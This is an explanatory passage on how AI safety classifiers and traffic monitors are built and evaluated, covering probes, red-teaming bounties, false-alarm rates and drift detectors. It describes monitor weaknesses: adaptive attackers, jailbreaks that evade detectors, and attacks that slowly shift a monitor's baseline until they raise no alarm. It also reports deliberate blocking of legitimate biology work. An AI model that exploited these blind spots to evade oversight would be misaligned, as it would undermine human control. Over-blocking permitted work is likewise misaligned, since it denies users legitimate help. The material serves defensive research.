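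These rates, reported as false positive rates, are probably the share of harmful prompts that T3 missed when its threshold accepted 95% of safe ones. One test used 250 safe prompts and 46 jailbreaks, and its rate of 4.35% matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. Another used 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, and its rate of 22.17% matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. If this reading is right, T3 flagged 5% of safe prompts in every test, which would mean 50,000 false alarms per million safe prompts.

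T3 may also do worse in live traffic because step 3 depends on the other prompts under test. The paper's theory assumes that those prompts all come from one distribution, either safe or harmful. A harmful prompt surrounded by other harmful prompts stands out because it has few safe reference prompts nearby. In real traffic, its nearest neighbours would nearly all be safe, and the ball around it would contain reference prompts in about the usual proportion, so step 3 would add little. The reported error rates were about 20 to 35% with the measurements from step 2 alone and 1 to 2% with the full method.

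In most of the tests, the safe and harmful prompts also came from different collections, so T3 could partly have been detecting which collection a prompt came from. Ganguly and colleagues ran a harder test with "safe" and "harmful" replies from a single collection, and no method did much better than chance. They attribute this to toxic language in many of the safe examples, and conclude that T3 works only if developers choose its safe examples carefully.

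The paper also reports that T3 works equally well across languages. On one set of toxic prompts in 14 languages, the area under the ROC curve stayed between 0.977 and 0.982. But the test compared the harmful prompts in every language with the same set of safe prompts, and it did not separately measure the false positive rate on harmless prompts in each language. A detector that flagged everything in Korean would get a high score for Korean. T3 may do better, because multilingual embeddings tend to place translations close together, but showing this would require a test on harmless translations like the Swahili ones in MOOD.

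## Safety classifiers built for production at Anthropic and Google

The MOOD and T3 experiments used collected conversations, so a false alarm affected nobody. On live traffic, a false alarm may block a real user's request. The classifier also has to run on every conversation, which takes a lot of compute if it is itself a language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dealt with both problems.

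Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on artificial conversations, which developers generate from a "constitution", a set of rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable. The classifiers in the paper cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They detect these known kinds of harm, not novelty, so a strange but harmless conversation should pass, and a new kind of harm that the rules don't cover probably would too. A novelty detector on the same traffic would still face the same limits on compute and false alarms, and Anthropic has published figures for both.

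### A cheap probe and a costlier classifier

Anthropic's 2025 system judged prompts and replies separately, so it could miss harm that was clear only when the two were read together. Its replacement, an "exchange classifier", reads the reply in the context of the prompt while Claude is still writing. It worked better but cost about 50% more to run.

To reduce compute, Anthropic trained a newer exchange classifier and put a model about a third of its size in front of it. The small model screened every exchange and escalated about 10% of them to the larger one. Flagging so many harmless exchanges was acceptable because escalation led only to a second check, not a refusal. If the larger model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the combination uses 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43 units, and the small model accounts for 77% of that.

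The final version, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaces the small model with an activation probe, a very small classifier that takes another model's activations as input. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. It escalates 5.5% of traffic, which brings the total to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous figure.

At each token t, the probe estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

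p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t contains the activations from all of Claude's layers, W and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers average the score before this conversion over 16 consecutive tokens, so one odd token can't cause an alarm.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, which creates a difficulty. Two exchanges may begin identically, but only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% for the shared opening, even though the opening is harmless. The researchers therefore give more weight to tokens with high scores:

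w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

where z_t is the averaged score at token t, the sum runs over all tokens s, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. The harmless opening then has little influence on training, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange brings a large penalty.

For an escalated exchange, the final score combines the probe with the larger classifier:

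z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Combining the probe with the larger classifier helps because they make somewhat different mistakes. On exchanges collected from testers, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the scores of two separate language-model classifiers did with each other. This is an improvement on the ensemble in MOOD, whose five guard models behaved much like a single model. But the probe and the larger classifier were trained on the same kind of data, so both may miss a harm that the data don't cover.

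Such a system can't catch anything that the probe fails to escalate. If the probe escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the final score catches 95% of those, overall recall is 93%. In the earlier two-stage version, the developers therefore set the small model's threshold to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from internal testing.

### From a public dataset to live traffic

The threshold for refusing a request has to keep false alarms low. For most of the classifiers in the paper, Anthropic chose the threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. Some of those conversations may be harmful, so this fixes the flag rate rather than the false positive rate, much as CMS fixes the rate of its trigger.

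Anthropic then tested the final system in a shadow deployment, in which it scored real traffic but its decisions had no effect. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The 2025 system's reported flag rate was 0.38%, more than seven times as high.

That comparison exaggerates the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the 2025 design and measured it alongside the newer ones:

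| System | Relative cost | Flag rate on live traffic | Serious failures found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe and larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system flagged about a third less traffic than the rebuilt design, but more than either of the two intermediate systems. Its clearest advantage is its lower cost.

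At the same threshold, the exchange classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat but only 0.038% of live traffic. The difference happened to favour Anthropic, but it shows that a rate measured on one collection of conversations may not hold for another. A shadow deployment avoids this problem by using the company's own traffic, although the rate may still change later. Users may also rephrase and resend refused requests, which a shadow deployment can't capture because it refuses nothing.

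Because this traffic is unlabelled, the flag rate mixes right and wrong flags. If b is the base rate of harmful exchanges, then

flag rate = (1 − b) × false positive rate + b × recall

Every false alarm is a flag, so a flag rate of 0.05% means at most 500 false alarms per million exchanges. The flag rate does not measure how many harmful exchanges the classifier misses. If 10 of the million exchanges were harmful, the 500 flags could include all 10 or none of them.

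### Paying people to find misses

Anthropic pays people to look for inputs that the classifiers miss, a practice called red-teaming. It gave testers eight questions about weapons and offered up to $35,000 for getting a protected model to answer them. A language model compared each answer with a checklist. An answer counted as harmful if it satisfied at least half as many items as an unprotected model's answer. The researchers recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when one method worked on more than five questions, and called a method universal if it worked on all eight.

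Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal method. Red-teaming resembles an injection test because it uses inputs known to be harmful, but testers change their inputs after each failure, while artificial gravitational waves aren't adjusted to evade the search.

One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts doesn't mean that the classifier misses one harmful request in 198,000. Many attempts were probably small steps towards a method that never worked, and real attackers may try different methods. One vulnerability is also too few for a firm comparison with the rebuilt 2025 design. At that design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but if discoveries were independent, there would still be a 12% chance of finding one or none.

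The result also depends on who tests the system. No participant in the paid programme found a universal method against the version with two language models, but expert testers outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Testing on a fixed collection of harmful exchanges measures something closer to recall. The researchers tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work they had not used in training. When they set the probe's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the attack success rate was about 1.4%. This figure is easier to compare between classifiers than hours of testing, but it may be too low because a fixed collection can't adapt to the probe.

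### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers tested the probes on inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not on the model's replies. Cybersecurity is difficult for a classifier because defenders and attackers ask similar questions. For example, a request to explain how a past data breach happened is usually harmless.

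The researchers measured nine kinds of error separately. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, with the probe they selected for further experiments. The first four rows are false positives and the other five are misses.

| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flags short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags short, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
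| Flags harmless security conversations with several turns | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Flags long ordinary prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Misses short harmful prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses harmful conversations with several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses long harmful prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses harmful prompts altered by known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses prompts from automated red-teaming | 42.5% | 20.7% |

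The probe does better than Flash on known jailbreaks but misses twice as many of the prompts from automated red-teaming, and a single average would not show most of this variation.

Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of the errors on separate validation data. False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, misses 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. They would therefore accept almost ten more percentage points of misses in one test set to avoid one more point of false alarms on ordinary prompts. This makes sense if nearly all real traffic is ordinary. They also took the validation and test data from different distributions, which is a harder test of a threshold than using the same distribution for both.

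Even so, a false positive rate of 0.7% would mean 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts. The researchers therefore tested a combination in which the probe classifies the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a language model. With about 8% of inputs going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, though the uncertainties were large.

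### Why long inputs are difficult

Most of the probes learned only from short prompts. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, nearly all of them computer code. This change affected different probes in opposite ways:

| Probe | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
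| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Sum of ten or more highest token scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Averaging fails here for the same reason perplexity did in MOOD. In an ordinary average, 100 harmful tokens out of 900,000 carry only about 0.01% of the weight. One alternative takes the highest token score under each of 20 learned scoring rules and adds up the 20 scores. It missed none of the long harmful prompts but flagged most of the harmless ones, because a longer prompt has more chances to contain a high-scoring token by accident, which is the look-elsewhere effect within a single input.

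The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a short harmful passage can stand out but a single odd token has less influence. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. The error rates above come from test sets, not from that deployment. The researchers also say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the classifier.

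### Over-blocking in 2026

Anthropic's later classifiers cover more subjects and flag more requests that are harmless. In June 2026 the company launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. Flagged requests went to a less capable Claude model instead of being refused. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests.

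Five per cent is 100 times the earlier 0.05%, but a session can contain many exchanges. If each exchange independently had a 0.1% chance of being flagged, a session of 50 exchanges would have a 4.9% chance of at least one flag. The wider range of subjects probably also raised the rate.

Much of the over-blocking was deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. It considered the possible harm from misuse serious enough to justify the false positives. In August it rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In testing, this reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about laboratory results or symptoms became less likely to trigger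 the classifier, but professional work in virology and toxicology remained blocked.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes the same combination of a probe and a larger classifier for cybersecurity. The company expected Fable 5.1 to have significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than its Opus 5 model. It chose a "wider safety margin" because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks.

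To measure over-blocking more directly, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of them Fable 5.1's classifiers would block. This estimates the false positive rate for one kind of harmless request, which an overall flag rate does not, though the language model may mislabel some sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's.

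Outside companies also tested the new safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on them and didn't obtain a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. An automated attacker from Gray Swan obtained useful information for 2 of 200 questions, both on subjects that have legitimate and harmful uses.

### Checking traffic with a stronger model

Researchers can also look for misses by having a more capable model read the same conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, use this approach to evaluate a method in which Claude judges each conversation immediately after replying. Claude states whether the conversation may involve harm, what kind, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

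On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so a harmful conversation that both models miss doesn't lower the reported recall. A 1% false positive rate is much too high for automatic refusals, but the priority scores let reviewers start with the most serious cases.

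Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. The method can cover any violation of the company's usage policy, so it may catch harms that have no separate classifier. However, it checks conversations only for harm and does not test whether they are unusual.

A stronger model can also search old traffic after a classifier has failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how an internal setting stopped the system from blocking flagged conversations and from recording the flags. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every user message from the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from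 the red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Since people read only 92 transcripts, that conclusion depends heavily on Sonnet 5's recall.

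## Detecting change in the traffic that safety classifiers see

The flag rates from Anthropic's shadow deployment describe one month of traffic, but traffic changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists new kinds of prompt, new users, updates to the model and adversarial use among the causes. A threshold that worked last month can then fail unnoticed. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% produces no error message. Detecting the drop requires labeled inputs, and in production those labels typically don't arrive in real time.

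Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured one such decline. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from ten months of 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining a detector every week on its own labels kept the miss rate to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. But the researchers say this works only while jailbreaks change gradually, because a detector can't learn from a completely new attack that it labels harmless.

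Without labels, an operator can still monitor the distribution of a classifier's scores to detect changes in the traffic as a whole that can't be detected from any single input. When the distribution changes, the CMS controller moves the threshold, whereas a shift monitor raises an alarm so that someone can investigate.

### Comparing recent scores with a frozen reference

Leong's main monitor works as follows:

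1. Record the classifier's scores for the first w inputs, all harmless, and freeze them as a reference. Leong used a w of 100 or 200.
2. Keep a sliding window of the latest w scores.
3. After each input, compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance between the window and the reference.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The KS distance is

D = max over x of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|

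where F(x) is the share of scores that are at most x. If 95% of the reference scores are at most 0.2, but only 60% of the scores in the window are, then D is at least 0.35.

To set the threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams with no change, noted the largest distance in each, and took the 97th percentile of these 50 values. Using the largest distance accounts for the many comparisons made along a stream, but only for streams about as long as these 50.

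The test streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. Leong tried five kinds of shift on four classifiers, with 20 random seeds and both window sizes, for 800 runs. The shifted prompts were paraphrases of harmful requests, requests in Singlish (a mixture of English and other languages spoken in Singapore), harmful passages inside long texts, jailbreaks from public collections, and harmful requests with a computer-optimised suffix.

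A monitor that raised alarms constantly would "detect" every shift, so Leong paired each run with a control, a stream of 500 harmless prompts with no shift. A detection counted only if the alarm came at or after the shift and the control triggered no alarm. The monitor met this standard in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). It raised an alarm in every run, so the 106 failures were false alarms, either before the shift or on the control, rather than missed shifts.

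With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The table gives the average for both window sizes together.

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long texts | Public jailbreaks | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

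No classifier was fastest on every shift, so a monitor tested on one classifier may not work equally well on another.

The monitor raised false alarms on 2.0% of the control streams for Text-Moderation and 9.5% for DeBERTa. The controls weren't fully independent, because the 500 prompts they used also formed one of the calibration streams. Even at a 2% rate, a service that receives a million inputs a day, or 2,000 stretches of 500, would get about 40 false alarms a day unless the operator checked only a sample of the traffic.

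### What the monitor can and can't detect

Leong cautions that the shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless. An alarm may therefore reflect a higher share of harmful prompts as well as new wording, and the test doesn't show whether the classifier became less accurate.

The long texts illustrate this by accident, because Leong's software cut every text after 1,000 characters. For two-thirds of the long texts, the classifiers therefore scored only the harmless material around the harmful passage. The monitor still detected this shift in 143 of 160 runs.

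The shift was also total, since every prompt after the 500th came from the new source. After 40 such prompts, a window of 100 is 40% new material. In real traffic, a new attack would probably make up a much smaller share. If a fraction f of the inputs comes from a new source and the rest stay the same, the distribution of scores becomes

F_mixed(x) = (1 − f) F_old(x) + f F_new(x)

so

F_mixed(x) − F_old(x) = f [F_new(x) − F_old(x)]

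The bracket has an absolute value of at most 1, so the KS distance can't exceed f, apart from random variation. In one of Leong's tests on DeBERTa, the threshold was 0.292, and the monitor detected a change to 30% of the prompts in only 4 of 10 streams. When Leong enlarged the reference from 100 scores to 500, random variation shrank, the threshold fell to 0.187, and the monitor detected the change in all 10 streams.

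A larger reference doesn't help with very rare harm. If 10 inputs in a million are harmful, f is 0.00001. Random variation in a window of w scores is roughly 1/√w, so a change that small would stand out only in a window of about 10 billion inputs, or 27 years of traffic at a million a day. A KS monitor can show that users have started to behave differently, but it can't replace a classifier that judges individual conversations.

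A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better at finding small, lasting changes. It adds up how far each score exceeds its normal value and resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative, so small excesses can build up over thousands of inputs. In Leong's simulation, it detected a change affecting 4% of the traffic after about 930 inputs, with a detection rate of at least 80%. The KS monitor reached that rate only when the change affected 20% of the traffic.

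Varied but harmless prompts can also set off the KS monitor. Leong tested this for DeBERTa with 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, to imitate production traffic. With thresholds set on the original, more uniform prompts, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixed prompts lowered it to 2.6%.

This directly violates the universality assumption. Recalibration solved the problem for that mixture, but an operator would have to repeat it whenever the mixture changed. The true effect may also be larger, because Leong excluded prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing. CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run on mixed traffic but barely changed in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

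### Repeated checks and betting tests

The look-elsewhere effect also applies to repeated checks over time. Medical researchers met this problem when analysing trials before all the patients had enrolled. McPherson showed that ten unadjusted looks at the data can raise the false positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), 100 looks raised it to 37.6%. A monitor on live traffic checks the data indefinitely, and Farran (2026) notes in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if repeated forever.

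Betting tests avoid this. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the rank-based p-value of each new input. If the inputs are exchangeable, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the gambler sets the payoffs so that the bets are then fair. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use bets that multiply the gambler's wealth by

h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, the factor is 1.5 − p, so small p-values make money and large ones lose it. The average factor is 1 as long as nothing has changed. A sequence of wealth whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale.

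Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how lucky the gambler can be:

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that in a series of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling one's money is at most 50%. Similarly, if the monitor's wealth starts at $1 and it raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $100, the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs.

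Suppose the traffic changes and every p-value is now 0.1. Each bet then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.4. Starting from $1, the gambler passes $100 after 14 inputs, because 1.4¹⁴ is about 111. Together, the 14 p-values are strong evidence of a change, even though none is remarkable alone.

However, the gambler may have lost money before the change. On unchanged traffic, a few large wins balance many small losses on average, but the gambler's wealth typically shrinks by about 4% per bet.

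| Inputs before the change | Typical wealth at the change | Inputs needed to reach $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | 14 |
| 100 | $0.011 | 28 |
| 1,000 | about $10⁻²⁰ | 149 |

One remedy is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which starts a new gambler with $1 at every input and raises an alarm when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches c. It gives up Ville's limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but guarantees that the average wait for one is at least c inputs. This is closer to the false-alarm rate that gravitational-wave astronomers use. At a million inputs a day, one false alarm a month requires a c of 30 million. In the example above, the gambler who starts at the change would reach $30 million after 52 inputs, so a very strict limit on false alarms need not delay detection much when the change is large.

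Betting tests raise fewer false alarms than tests that don't correct for repeated checks. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares the two on two sets of language-model evaluations. A standard rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams in one set and 67% in the other, compared with 3% for a betting test. The betting test still detected 83% to 100% of the real changes.

Betting tests can also be less sensitive. On three other data streams, *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) reports that a betting test detected 17% to 67% of shifts, while a generic sequential test detected 79% to 89%. Leong at first found that a betting test beat the KS monitor on weak shifts, but withdrew the claim after noticing that the betting test had more reference data. With equal data, the average delay was 27.5 prompts for the KS monitor and 35.7 for the betting test.

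The guarantee also requires the bets to be fair. Leong's betting test needs the average score of harmless traffic, which an operator can only estimate. In a simulation with a nominal false-alarm limit of 5%, the actual rate was at most 0.8% when the average was known but reached 4.5% when Leong estimated it from 500 scores. If harmless traffic drifts, the bets are no longer fair, and the test can raise an alarm when there is no new threat.

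### Reweighting old calibration data

After an alarm, the operator needs a new calibration but has no labels for the new traffic. Leong tried to adapt the old labelled data with weighted conformal prediction. Ordinary conformal prediction gives each input a set of plausible labels, which here can contain "harmful", "harmless", both or neither. The system abstains unless the set contains exactly one label. If the calibration data and the new inputs are exchangeable, the set contains the right label at a chosen rate, called the coverage, and Leong aimed for 90%.

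The weighted version gives each old example x a weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

so that examples typical of the new traffic count for more. This restores the coverage if only the mix of inputs has changed and the weights are accurate. Nobody knows the two densities, so Leong trained a simple logistic classifier to tell old inputs from new ones by their embeddings, and used its odds that x was new as the weight. For stability, Leong kept all weights between 0.1 and 10.

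The embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and there were only a few hundred examples, so the logistic classifier could separate old inputs from new ones perfectly for three of the four safety classifiers. In those three cases, it gave every old example almost no chance of being new, so every weight fell to the same minimum of 0.1 and the weighting had no effect.

A common diagnostic, the effective sample size, fails to reveal the problem:

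effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

With 300 weights of 0.1, this gives 30²/3, or 300, the highest possible value. An operator might take that as a sign that the reweighting went well. The table shows coverage with the public jailbreaks.

| Classifier | Before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 82.5% | 98.5% | 88 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% | 81% | 300 |
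| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 54% | 56% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69% | 76.5% | 300 |

Leong then compressed the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. The logistic classifier could no longer separate the groups perfectly, and coverage rose to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. At 128 dimensions, coverage collapsed again for both.

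The recovery in coverage is less impressive than it looks. All the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, which violates the method's main assumption that only the mix of inputs changes. Leong also didn't measure how often the system abstained by returning both labels. Such a set always includes the right label, so high coverage may only reflect abstentions. Better estimates of the weights might not be enough, since *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) gives an example in which the method fails even with the true weights.

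### Telling harmful change from harmless change

WATCH combines betting tests with reweighting, so that a harmless change need not raise an alarm. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a hospital patient's risk of sepsis. If the hospital starts to receive more young adults, whom the model handles well, the model does not need retraining. If the hospital receives patients much older than those in the training data, or a new microbe makes children severely ill, the predictions may become dangerous.

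WATCH runs two betting tests side by side. One looks only at the inputs. The other looks at how far each prediction is from the true outcome, and begins to reweight the calibration data once the input test detects a change. Together they suggest a cause:

| Input test | Prediction test | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | Stays quiet | Harmless change |
| Detects a change | Raises an alarm | Inputs too different to adapt to |
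| Stays quiet | Raises an alarm | Same inputs, but different outcomes |

Prinster and colleagues shifted data from a medical spending survey in a way that did not reduce coverage. An ordinary betting test raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. On photographs, WATCH raised no alarm for mild changes in brightness but did for a severe one. In three datasets, it detected harmful changes in outcomes after 116 to 190 inputs on average, compared with 537 to 803 for an earlier betting test that tracked errors directly.

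The main obstacle to using the prediction test on a chatbot is that the test needs the true outcome for every input. A hospital eventually learns which patients developed sepsis, but nobody reads most chatbot conversations. WATCH also estimates its weights with a classifier, and its experiments used tabular data and small images, so the collapse Leong found could recur with a language model's embeddings.

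A practical compromise is to collect labels only after an alarm. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trained small probes on the activations of Llama Guard 3 to estimate how likely each of its verdicts was to be wrong. An alarm sounds when doubtful verdicts become more common, and reviewers then label a fresh sample for retraining the probes.

To test detection, Sandoval and Topcu added prompts and replies from a category of harm that the probes had not trained on, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They did this ten times for each of ten categories. The alarm sounded in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of traffic, by which point about 420 items from it would have arrived. A KS monitor on Llama Guard's scores also detected the change in all 100 runs, typically at 13.4%, but it raised no false alarms on 90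 unchanged streams, compared with 14 for the probes. The probes are still useful after a change is detected, since retraining them in a separate test restored the earlier performance in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels.

Monitoring overall change can miss a small group of inputs that matters for safety. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) therefore track attacks on identity groups and missed toxic comments separately from changes in wording. They found shifts in the attacks and missed comments that a measure of overall wording did not detect. Counting missed comments requires labels, so they suggest using delayed reviews or disagreement between models instead in live use.

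A further risk of updating the reference after every alarm is that the monitor may come to treat attacks as normal. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences of attacks, and after each successful repair they added the latest attack to the monitor's reference for normal traffic. In one sequence, attacks eventually made up more than half of the reference. Two of the five sequences ended with an attack that raised no alarm because the reference contained so many earlier ones. Without an alarm, no reviewer labelled a sample, so nobody could tell whether the attack was doing harm.

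## Data assumptions that hold for instruments and fail for AI traffic

Attackers can gradually change what a monitor treats as normal. Physicists don't have this problem, because particles and black holes don't adapt to detectors. Physicists' methods depend on this and five other assumptions about data, all of which hold less well for AI traffic.

| Assumption | Support in science | AI traffic | Partial substitute |
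|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data follow one fixed law | The laws of physics stay the same | Users bring new tasks and languages | Frequent recalibration, or a declared operating domain |
| Data without the signal are available | Time slides, sidebands and simulations | Harmful requests arrive among harmless ones | Reading the highest-scoring calibration inputs |
| A second, independent instrument exists | Detectors at distant sites | Monitors read the same text and share errors | Logs and other records outside the conversation |
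| Nobody shapes the input to pass | Nature doesn't respond to the search | Attackers do | Repeated red-teaming |
| An excess over many events is enough | Physicists can collect data for years | A monitor must judge one input in seconds | Searching stored traffic for clusters |
| Unusual events are worth keeping | A false alarm uses some disk space | A false alarm may block a user | A second check before any refusal |

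### One fixed law for ordinary data

Proton collisions follow the same laws every year, but the machines that produce and measure them change. *Future of Artificial Intelligence for Science in Japan 2024 Community Report* (Itow, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that accelerator beams drift as the environment changes and components age. Physicists can often correct for drift because they can measure its causes. For example, CMS counts collision points to track pile-up, and LIGO's sensors record vibrations and magnetic fields.

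An operator can also measure some properties of chatbot traffic, such as language, conversation length and the tools the assistant uses, and could set a separate threshold for each combination. But a conformal threshold with a false positive rate of 0.05% needs at least 1,999 ordinary inputs, so covering every combination of 50 languages and 20 kinds of task would require about two million. A new kind of task would have no calibration data.

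Recalibrating one threshold for all the traffic takes less data. It corrected the extra false alarms that Leong's shift monitor raised on mixed prompts, but the new threshold is reliable only until the mixture changes again.

### Declaring an operating domain

Engineers who build self-driving cars and other autonomous systems deal with changing conditions by declaring an operating domain, a list of the conditions they designed the system for, such as the country, the amount of rain and the maximum wind speed. Hodge and colleagues explain that the safety argument applies only inside this domain. If a monitor detects that the system has left it, the system can call a human operator or switch to a safer mode with reduced performance.

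This partly restores the universality assumption. The engineers no longer have to predict what the world will be like, because they only have to recognise conditions outside the range they planned for. Some of these conditions are easy to recognise. For example, a rain gauge can detect rain that is too heavy without machine learning.

However, a domain limits which conditions may occur, but not how often. Suppose a car's anomaly detector has a false positive rate of 0.1% in dry weather and 2% in rain, and both conditions are inside the domain. If it rains during 5% of the driving, the overall rate is about 0.2%. In a wet month with rain during half the driving, the rate is about 1%, five times as high, although the car has never left its domain.

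Some changes are also hard to express as limits on measurable quantities. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that has worked with medical staff and begins to deal with patients. Owners may also deliberately take a system outside its domain, for example by importing a car designed for American roads into Britain. Engineers can make the system enforce its limits, but that makes it less useful in new settings.

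The approach is least useful for systems with the broadest intended use. A car at the highest level of autonomy must be able to drive anywhere, so its domain excludes nothing. A general-purpose chatbot is in much the same position, because its developers want it to handle almost any request.

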